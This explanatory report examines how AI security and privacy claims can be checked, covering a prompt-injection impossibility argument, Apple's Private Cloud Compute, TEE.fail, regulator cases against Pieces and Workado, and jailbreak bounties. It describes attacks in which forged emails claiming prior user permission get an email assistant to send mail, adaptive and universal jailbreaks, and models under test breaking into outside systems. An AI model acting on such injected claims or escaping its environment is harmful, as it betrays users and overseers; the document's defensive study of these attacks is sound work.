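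The proof uses two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has made it look appropriate. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly withholds the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A better model can't reduce the total without more information.

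Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist. For example, if the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, it can tell a true claim from a false one. But they argue that attackers can invent an unlimited number of claims, and each verification method covers only some of them.

The main attack experiment used an email assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. An attacking model wrote emails for 150 scenarios and revised them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate series. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

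CaMeL would probably have stopped most of these attacks. If a user asks only for a summary, CaMeL's program has no sending step, and a message forged to look like the user's still carries a tag showing that it arrived in an email. The 96.7% is strong evidence against relying on the model's judgment, but it doesn't measure how well CaMeL works, because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested only classifiers, a safety-trained model and ordinary agents.

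The impossibility argument applies to CaMeL when a task requires trusting what an email says. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay all refunds that the department head has approved, and the emails are the only record. CaMeL's policy can allow a payment based on a forged approval, block payments with real approvals, or ask the user. Its guarantee holds in all three cases because the payment was part of the program from the start. Asking the user helps only if the user checks the approval.

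*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate the two claims. It considers separately whether an agent pursues an authorized objective, whether each action serves that objective, whether its instructions come from an authenticated source, and whether its data flows respect permissions. CaMeL's strongest guarantees concern the sources of instructions and the flow of data. The refund case depends on whether the payment serves the user's objective, which CaMeL can't determine from tags. Relative security doesn't settle the case either, because an improper payment can occur without revealing a secret.

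The CaMeL claim and the impossibility argument can therefore both be true. CaMeL can prevent actions and data flows that its rules forbid, but no set of rules can always identify the appropriate action when the agent lacks the facts to decide.

The two sides disagree about how much useful work a restricted agent can still do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the unclear cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, and argue that separating instructions from data is adequate only for simple uses. CaMeL's restrictions lower the score on AgentDojo by only seven percentage points, but the benchmark has few open-ended tasks, so it may understate the loss. A better test would take a sample of real requests and count how many require an agent to act on a claim it can't verify.

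## Apple Private Cloud Compute: privacy claims outsiders can inspect

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent protect a user from outsiders, but the company that runs the model can usually still read every request. Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to remove that access. Its servers handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

A server has to decrypt a request to answer it. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, would avoid this, but it can't yet handle large models, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm. Apple therefore has to show that its servers won't keep the requests they decrypt or pass them on.

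### What Apple promised

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service in 2024, the company wrote that the personal data these servers receive is accessible to nobody but the user, "not even to Apple". PCC uses a request only to answer it and deletes the data afterward, and even staff with administrative access can't read it. Apple set itself five requirements:

- Stateless computation: a server keeps nothing from a request once it has answered, including in logs.
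- Enforceable guarantees: technical measures enforce the protections, and these don't depend on outside equipment such as the machines that distribute traffic.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: nobody can go after a chosen person's data without attempting a broad attack that Apple would probably notice.
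- Verifiable transparency: researchers can check that the software keeps these promises and that the servers really run that software.

Apple's threat model qualifies the absolute claim "not even to Apple". It includes attackers with physical access to a server, who might extract data while the server is processing it. Apple says these attackers couldn't target a particular user. A device encrypts each request for only some of the servers, and the system that proposes those servers has no information identifying the user.

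If the device encrypted each request for a random 0.5% of servers, one compromised server could decrypt few requests overall. But it would have a 39% chance of being able to decrypt at least one of 100 requests from the same person. The attacker wouldn't know whose request it was unless the text revealed it.

The promise also covers only PCC. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) found that Apple's writing tools used PCC, while Siri sent messaging data and location to other Apple servers.

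### How a device checks a server

PCC relies on attestation, by which a server proves to a device which software it is running. The process has six steps:

1. Apple computes measurements of each software release, which are short digital fingerprints of its code, and adds them to a public log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware allows only code that Apple has signed and measured. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, guards the keys that decrypt requests and prevents anyone from copying them.
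3. The server produces an attestation, a signed statement that ties its measurements to its public key.
4. The user's device checks the server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the measurements in the log.
5. The device encrypts the request for servers that passed. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
6. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. Each time the server restarts, it also discards the key to its storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

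Apple can add entries to the log but can't secretly change or remove them. In this kind of log, each new state has a fingerprint that depends on all earlier entries, so anyone who saved an old fingerprint can detect tampering.

The log doesn't stop Apple from adding a bad release. Apple committed to publishing each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates came out first. A release with a back door could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Apple would still leave permanent evidence of the release, which is a strong deterrent for a company that promotes its products as private.

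### What outsiders can verify

In October 2024, Apple released tools for testing these claims. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the server software, with minor changes, in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can download each release, compare it with the log, send requests to a demonstration model, and test changes to the software. Apple also published the source code of some important components under a limited-use license, including the filter that controls which logs leave a server.

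Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who can remotely run any code with any privileges on a server. It offers up to $250,000 for getting a user's request data out of the protected servers, or up to $150,000 if the attacker needs a privileged position on the network. These categories come close to meeting Herley's demand that vendors state beforehand what observation would prove a claim wrong.

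The hardware is harder for outsiders to check. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and inspects the server again at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process. The server then receives its certificate. A user's device can check the certificate but not the inspections behind it. If Apple issued a certificate for a tampered server, the device would presumably trust it.

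Each quarter, Apple publishes an auditor's report on how it sets up and protects PCC servers. As of July 2026, the latest report covered the year to April 30. The reports provide some evidence for Apple's claims about setup, but they don't show what happens to a request, because the auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

The software is also only partly open to inspection. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't compile the published source code into exactly the programs Apple distributes. Inspectors have to study the distributed programs, which lack the names that programmers gave to their parts and are much harder to read than source code.

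### What researchers have found

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent Private Cloud Compute more than 40,000 requests. They confirmed that the devices follow the published protocol, but found that some of the servers' checks were weaker than Apple had documented.

The weak checks are on the tokens that show a device may use PCC. The device receives a long-lived token and exchanges it anonymously for one-time tokens, so Apple can limit use without learning who is asking. Dittmar and colleagues found that a one-time token worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted a long-lived token from one device with one-time tokens from another, although according to Apple's documentation they checked that the tokens matched. They didn't verify the long-lived token's signature either, although the published source code includes that check.

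These gaps mainly weaken Apple's defenses against people who overuse the service, and don't let anyone read a request. A separate design choice affects privacy more directly, because it gives the server that handles a request enough information to link the request's one-time token to the long-lived token, and so to recognize other requests made with the same long-lived token. Apple reduces the risk by giving only that server all the information needed to make the link. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

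The missing signature check shows why source code alone isn't enough, because someone who had read only the code would have believed the servers performed the check. Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's claim to keep nothing, but a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

A researcher at the security company Sentry found a flaw in the program that prepares a PCC server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with full system privileges and redirect the server's operational measurements to an outside machine. Apple had promised that only approved logs and measurements could leave a server, and that its design would protect user data even if the software had errors.

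Apple writes in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) that an attacker "in a privileged network position may be able to leak sensitive information". The record lists the flaw as medium severity with no known exploitation, and identifies the release that fixed it. Apple paid $150,000, its top reward for attacks that expose user data from such a position. The demonstration ran in the research environment, so it exposed no real user's requests.

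The researcher found the flaw using Apple's tools, which counts in favor of Apple's openness. But a user's device wouldn't have detected it through attestation, because the flaw was in software Apple had approved.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, make this point more generally. Let m(B) be the measurement of a program B and L the set of measurements in the log. A device accepts a server running B if

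the attestation of m(B) is valid, and m(B) ∈ L

Neither condition concerns what B does with the data. Husain and Nguyen illustrated this by building two small photo-processing servers and putting both on an approved list. Both passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data derived from each photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly.

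They ran a simulation and don't claim that Apple does this. Their result follows almost directly from the setup, because they approved the dishonest program themselves. In PCC, researchers could in principle find such code in the published software. The privacy claim therefore depends on people examining each release closely, which Apple makes harder by publishing programs that outsiders can't rebuild from source.

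Husain and Nguyen discuss Apple Reference Image, a newer feature that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw photograph to PCC, which checks and develops it. Apple says in its privacy notice that it can't access the raw photograph, but that PCC sends it camera identifiers and some details about the photograph. Apple may keep some of these records after the user turns the feature off. In 2024, Apple had promised that PCC would retain no user data "in any form" after answering an AI request. The notice discloses the difference, but a user who knew only the earlier promise wouldn't expect it.

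### The move to Google Cloud

PCC originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple began running its most demanding AI tasks on Google's servers, which use Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). Apple's own servers remain in use, according to InfoQ (2026).

The new servers use confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory so that the operator of the physical computer can't read it. The processor can also attest to what the virtual machine runs. Intel's version is called TDX.

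Apple said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its five requirements "remain exactly the same" and that Apple devices would still trust only software Apple had approved. It also wrote that the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, so some protections were not yet in place for part of 2026. The announcement does not list the missing protections.

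Apple supplements confidential computing with a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware in use. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also applies its transparency rules to the software on the physical computer. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, says that the two companies built an open-source version of that software for this purpose.

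These measures address some objections to hosting PCC with another company, but they add firmware and suppliers that users have to trust. Apple promised to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which would let them test more than a virtual copy. It planned to update its security guide and research program later in 2026.

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI security that June, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). The top level requires public logs, as well as defenses against hardware tampering and subtle leaks. The scale is useful for comparing services, but Apple designed it around protections it says PCC has.

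### Google's Private AI Compute

In November 2025, Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". As with PCC, relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address, and the servers discard data after a session.

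Apple's and Google's services differ in who checks the servers. An Apple device itself compares a server's attestation with the public log. A phone using Google's service relies on a public key built into its software. Google's key service decrypts data only for a server that Borg Prime, Google's central control system, has authorized after checking its attestation. The phone therefore depends on Google to do the check properly.

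Google publishes fingerprints of the programs before they handle requests. At launch, however, it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence or extended its bounty program specifically to the service, though it planned to do both.

Google paid NCC Group, a security consultancy, for an audit by ten consultants that took 100 person-days in total. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that the timing of requests might reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. They rated this as hard to exploit, and Google replied that so many people use the system at once that requests are difficult to match to individuals.

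Some of the auditors' checks depended on Google. They had no direct access, so they watched over a shared screen as Google made three programs crash, to confirm that crashing programs didn't save user data from memory. They also relied on Google's statement that only those three programs handled unprocessed user data.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a dishonest employee, and that data could be exposed only if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Google could authorize a modified server that copied user data. This contradicts Google's claim if "not available to Google" means that Google has no way to obtain the data.

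The auditors consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data. The same reasoning applies to Apple's own servers. Apple's public log and published software make it riskier for the company to secretly change the software, but they wouldn't reveal a secret change to a chip.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and Meta claims it can't read them during AI processing either.

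Meta's design is closer to Apple's than to Google's. The phone checks the server's attestation against a log of software fingerprints held by another company, and sends its request through an independent relay. Meta also committed to making the server software available to researchers. NCC Group reviewed this service too, in 2025. Unlike Apple at launch, Meta used confidential-computing hardware from AMD and Nvidia.

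### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas that confidential computing creates. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secrets from TEEs on Intel and AMD processors. The secrets included attestation keys, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine appear genuine. The researchers could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

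The chip makers replied that physical attacks lie outside their threat models. This position is consistent for a company that sells processors, since the owner of a data center can restrict physical access. It is less reassuring for a service whose operator claims that it can't read its users' data, because the operator itself has physical access to the hardware.

| Service | Who checks the attestation | Dependence on the hardware TEE.fail concerns |
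|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's servers | User's device, against a public log | None |
| PCC on Google Cloud | User's device, against a public log | Intel and Nvidia, with additional protections |
| Private AI Compute | Google's internal systems | AMD for the servers that handle requests; Google's own chips run the model |
| Private Processing | User's phone, against another company's log | AMD and Nvidia |

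TEE.fail didn't test Apple's servers, so it doesn't show that they would withstand a similar attack. Apple at least includes physical attackers in its threat model and describes how it limits them. On Google Cloud, Apple has to provide physical protection that the chip makers don't promise. An attacker who forged one vendor's attestation would still need to defeat a second vendor's for the most sensitive components. The attacker would also need a machine listed in Apple's hardware record, which an insider who tampered with a listed machine would already have.

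Google's service is exposed to dishonest employees, the threat its auditors found it strongest against. Anderson and colleagues didn't review the AMD platform, and their conclusion assumes that its isolation works. Google also relies on guards and other physical security at its data centers, which probably keep out strangers better than they keep out staff with a reason to be there.

Meta's claim depends on both the affected processors and the affected GPUs. The relay would still make it hard to single out one person's messages, but a tampered server could read any messages that reached it.

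## Pieces Technologies: a regulator questions an error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals generative AI software that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is something the model makes up. The claim was about accuracy when no attacker is involved, but it has the same form as the attack success rates that AI vendors publish. A hospital can't easily check a vendor's error rate the way researchers can check Apple's Private Cloud Compute, by downloading the software and looking for places where it breaks Apple's promises.

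### The settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces in a press release on September 18, 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time. Paxton's investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The press release gives no corrected rate, so readers can't tell how far off the state thought the figures were.

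Under the agreement, if Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers about risks and limitations that it knows of or could reasonably discover, and about misuses that could make the output less accurate.

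The settlement included no payment, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. But under *Voluntary Compliance*, a section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaching the settlement counts as evidence that the company broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices, which the company would have to rebut.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It described the five-year agreement as a demonstration of leadership and transparency. Because the two sides settled, no court ruled on the dispute.

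### Severe according to whom, and out of what?

A severe hallucination rate of 1 per 100,000 depends first on what counts as severe. An invented drug allergy might count, while a wrong admission date might not. Leaving out a real allergy could be just as dangerous, but it may not count as a hallucination because the model has made nothing up. The narrower the definition, the lower the rate. If one summary in 100 contained an error, and the company classed one in 1,000 of those errors as severe, it could truthfully advertise a rate of 1 per 100,000.

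Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. This is the same limit as for its "severe" rate, written as a percentage. Without definitions, a buyer can't tell whether "critical" and "severe" are different categories or the same one.

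The measured error rate also depends on how many errors the checking system catches. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picks summaries at random and a second AI checks them against the medical records. If that AI flags a possible severe hallucination, a physician reviews the summary and corrects it. The physician can dismiss false alarms but doesn't see the hallucinations the AI misses. If the AI caught only half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate would be twice the measured one.

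Pieces could estimate that share by planting known errors in summaries and counting how many the AI flags, as Apollo Research did when it inserted attacks into records of coding sessions. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though. Physicians could instead read summaries that the AI passed, but if severe errors are rare, they would have to read a very large number to find any.

The denominator matters as much. Suppose each summary contains 50 statements and the company counts each statement as one chance of error. A rate of 1 per 100,000 would then mean one severe hallucination in every 2,000 summaries. According to Fierce Healthcare, Pieces had announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Across 5.4 million summaries, that rate would mean about 54 severe hallucinations if the company counted summaries, and about 2,700 if it counted statements.

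### How many summaries someone would have to review

Take the simplest reading, in which each summary is one chance of error, and assume that reviewers notice every severe hallucination. The same bound that applied to the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code gives the number of summaries, n, that reviewers would have to read without finding one:

(1 − 0.00001)^n = 0.05

n ≈ 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

If the true error rate were 1 per 100,000 summaries or higher, a review of 300,000 summaries would have at most a 5% chance of finding no errors. At five minutes per summary, that review would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one physician.

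Each hallucination the reviewers do find raises the number needed to support the claim at the same level of confidence.

| Severe hallucinations found | Summaries needed to support a rate below 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 1,696,000 |

A company that was telling the truth could easily fail this test. If the true rate were 1 per 200,000, half the advertised rate, reviewers would have only a 22% chance of finding no errors in 300,000 summaries. Reviewing 1,051,000 summaries and accepting up to five errors would raise the chance of passing only to 57%.

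These figures also assume that errors are independent. If a false statement in one of a patient's summaries carried over into the next, reviewers would have to read more.

Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, which would need only 300,000 of the 5.4 million. Its second AI would have made the work practical, because a physician has to read only what the AI flags. But the result would then depend on the share of errors the AI catches. If it caught half of the severe hallucinations, the company would need 600,000 summaries without a confirmed case. A buyer who wanted to check the advertised rate would therefore need to know the number of summaries reviewed, the share of errors the AI catches, and the definition of "severe".

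### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal law against deceptive business practices. It has long held that an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the advertiser must have at least that much proof. A claim made without the required support can break the rule even if it later turns out to be true.

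This puts the burden of proof on the vendor. A customer who doubts an error rate of 1 per 100,000 can't review 300,000 medical summaries to check it, but the FTC can ask what evidence the vendor had when it published the number.

The rule doesn't cover vague praise, such as OpenAI's phrase "enterprise-grade data security". The Texas terms on metrics have a similar weakness, since Pieces could satisfy them by advertising none. Enforcement against bad numbers may therefore lead some vendors to publish no numbers at all. Texas partly offset this by also requiring Pieces to tell customers about known risks, whether or not it advertises a number.

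### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a detector meant to identify whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado claimed on its website that the detector was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023 to August 2024, it offered unlimited use for $49 a month.

The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, issued in August 2025, says the company took the 98.3% from students in Norway, who had published it as their model's result on academic text. The students had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They had trained it on summaries of academic research, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado didn't train or adjust the model, and didn't test it on the marketing copy and other everyday text that its customers submitted.

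The students had published evidence against Workado's claim in the same set of results that supported it. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-generated samples.

The two lower figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly, while the 53.2% covers only those written by AI. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model would have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly:

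(53.2% + 95.8%) / 2 = 74.5%

Such a detector would rarely accuse a human writer falsely but would miss nearly half of the AI texts. When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but the complaint doesn't support that wording. The FTC confused the two metrics in its own press release, so customers can hardly be expected to tell them apart without definitions.

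The final order requires Workado to stop advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim, according to the FTC. In the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado neither admits nor denies the allegations.

Workado's 98.3% figure came from a real test, but the advertisement applied it to conditions that the test didn't cover. In the Federal Register (2025), the FTC summarized the claim as covering "all types of text" from generative AI programs, and assessed whether the evidence supported a claim that broad. Security claims can fail in the same way. When Nasr and colleagues retested the defense MetaSecAlign, it let through 5% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. A vendor that tested only fixed attacks but advertised protection against prompt injection in general would be making the same mistake as Workado.

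The FTC does apply the law on deceptive advertising to security claims. In 2020, it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. An "as is" software contract may limit what a customer can recover, but it doesn't stop a regulator from acting against a deceptive advertisement.

A claim about resisting attackers would still be harder to judge than the claims by Pieces and Workado. A regulator can measure how often Pieces' software makes things up in ordinary use by checking a random sample of ordinary summaries. But attackers choose the emails they send, so a random sample of ordinary emails can't show how often attacks will succeed. The regulator would have to decide how strong an attacker the vendor should have tested against, and researchers don't agree on a standard for that.

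### Outside auditors by December 31

Outside auditors could do some of this checking before a claim reaches customers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire such auditors in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

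By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board review. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

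The reported terms include nothing about companies' security claims for their products. The White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That language followed a series of incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems.

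Some product protections could fall within those terms. When Rehberger got Claude Code to run his program, an agent did something on a computer that its user had not intended, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether auto mode is one of Anthropic's controls. The terms seem less likely to cover Google's claim that it can't access data in Private AI Compute, which concerns the company's own access and not the model's behavior. Microsoft and Apple are not among the six, so the accord doesn't apply to Copilot or Private Cloud Compute.

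Customers may not learn the results, because the auditors report to the board committee and the reported terms don't require companies to publish the findings. The quality of the audits is also uncertain. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that those who work properly aren't undercut by those who don't. Auditors have an interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable when each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

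The FTC could become involved if companies use the audits in their marketing. A company that said an outside auditor had found its product secure would be making an objective claim, and it would need evidence that the audit covered that product and reached that conclusion. Ruberry (2026) reported in October, in *Trump unveils AI task force*, that the FTC's chairman helps lead the White House task force that oversees the accord.

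## What a checkable security claim contains

An auditor can test a vendor's security claim only if the claim is specific enough to be shown false. Herley argued that people can observe a break-in but can never observe that a system is secure. So the most a vendor can honestly offer is a statement of what it tested, what happened and what result would prove the claim wrong. A complete statement has eight parts, and none of the vendors in the cases so far supplied all of them.

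### The eight parts

A security claim needs to state the product's version and settings because protection depends on both. OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't protect users who haven't switched it on. Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's classifier in March, but the classifier has since moved to a different model.

A security claim should name a recognizable event that the product protects against, such as a company file reaching an outside address. "Resists prompt injection" doesn't name such an event. Outsiders could hold Microsoft to its promise about Copilot mainly because Microsoft had explained what it counted as a security impact.

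The attacker's access and number of attempts can change a result completely. In Gray Swan's test, nearly all single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 failed, but attackers allowed up to a hundred tries usually succeeded.

Readers also need to know who chose the tests and how. A vendor that writes its own attacks tends to write ones it has already thought of, which its product withstands. The claim should name the testers and say who paid them, whether the vendor saw the tests beforehand, and whether the testers were free to publish a bad result. OpenAI has begun to set such rules for four outside organizations that evaluate its models and safeguards. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) has sections on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication.

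Results should be reported as counts with a confidence interval. No successful attacks in 20 attempts and none in 2,000 are both "0%", but if the attempts are independent, the 95% upper bounds on the success rate are 14% and 0.15%.

The vendor should state in advance what observation would refute the claim, because after an attack people can usually find a reason not to count it.

A security claim needs an expiry date even if the product never changes, because attackers get better. The date works best combined with an event that also ends the claim. OpenAI reviews its governance framework at least once every twelve months and updates it if a model's capabilities change materially, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A product claim could similarly expire on a set date or after a material change, whichever comes first.

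Finally, the vendor should say what it will do if the claim fails. Microsoft's Windows criteria have a column showing which failures Microsoft intends to fix. Users of auto mode learned what Anthropic would do only after Rehberger reported his attack.

### Rewriting "0% attack success rate"

Suppose a company sells an email assistant and wants to advertise a 0% attack success rate. The table gives a full version of the claim, with invented figures, and lists what the company would have to find out before publishing each part.

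| Part | Full claim | What the company has to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 4.2 with default settings | Whether all customers have this version and these defaults |
| Property | The assistant does not send mailbox contents to an outsider without the user's approval | Every route by which data can leave, including links and images |
| Attacker | Can email the user, has read the documentation, sees the assistant's replies, and gets 100 attempts per scenario | How many attempts a real attacker could make unnoticed, including practice on their own account |
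| Choice of tests | A named outside firm wrote 300 scenarios that the company had not seen, used an attacker that adapts after each failure, and was free to publish | Whether the firm's attacker is strong enough to break the assistant with its protections off |
| Result | Successes in 0 of 300 scenarios, with a 95% upper bound of 1.0%; with protections off, 210 of 300 | Whether the scenarios differ enough to count as separate observations |
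| Refutation | Seven or more successes in 300 new scenarios of the same kind, or one reusable attack that works in at least five of ten runs | Whether its terms of service allow outsiders to run such tests |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or any change to the model, filters or tools | How often those parts change |
| Response | The company withdraws the figure, tells customers within five days and treats the flaw as a vulnerability | Whether its staff can meet that deadline |

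The claim counts scenarios because attempts within one scenario are probably not independent, the same difficulty as with the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code. With no successes in 300 scenarios, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

To claim less than 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 scenarios with 100 attempts each, or 300,000 attempts in total, so it might prefer to publish the 1% figure.

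If the true share were exactly 1%, a new set of 300 scenarios would produce seven or more successes only about 3% of the time, so seven would be good evidence that the claim was wrong. A single reusable attack also refutes the claim, because the average can be low even when one method works almost everywhere. Rehberger's attack on auto mode would probably have counted as such an attack, though it had no effect on the average over the Trajectory Labs scenarios.

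The result with protections off matters as much as the zero with protections on. If the attacker had broken the unprotected assistant in only three scenarios, the test would show that the attacker was weak or the model was strong, but it would provide little evidence about the protections.

### A winning condition set in advance

In 2024, Anthropic invited outsiders to break its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gave participants in a bug bounty ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak.

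*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the accompanying paper, estimates the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The interval is wide because the researchers estimated the hours and checked them against what participants reported in a survey. Reporting the interval is useful because vendors often cite hours of testing as if they had measured them exactly.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the eight-level public challenge that followed, which ran on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from February 3 to 10, 2025. The filters held for five days. By the end, 339 active participants had made more than 300,000 attempts to interact with the model. Four had passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

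Anthropic had set the condition beforehand, so nobody had to argue afterward about whether a universal jailbreak would count. But the two results are hard to compare because Anthropic changed the system between the tests. The bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. By Anthropic's own measurements, the new version wrongly refused only 0.38% more harmless requests than an unguarded model and needed 23.7% more computing power, The Decoder reported. The larger crowd may have found a weakness that the smaller one missed, or the less restrictive version may have been easier to break.

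Even a winning condition set in advance contains choices that affect the result. "Detailed" needs a threshold, for example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of the filters, counts an answer as a successful attack if it earns at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer, so an answer that earned 49% would count as a success for the filters. The same paper counts attack attempts only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so that people who were just chatting don't inflate the total.

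### Rewriting "provably secure agent"

The phrase "provably secure" is no use to a buyer without the theorem and its assumptions. Some recent proofs come with both.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points that OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, already tested with generated inputs. Each theorem states that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Testing could not have established this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. The proof checker Rocq verified Claude's proofs.

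Besides the limit on input size, the theorems are explicitly restricted to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so their owners have good evidence about the library but no theorem about the program they run. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof covers only the fixed code, so it doesn't help anyone still running the old version.

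Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens with the need to prove that code is "free of bugs", a much broader property than the one it established. A library verified this way can still return wrong answers. However, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets it couldn't prove and inviting others to verify the work. Basing the theorems on existing tests also left the company less room to pick properties that were easy to prove.

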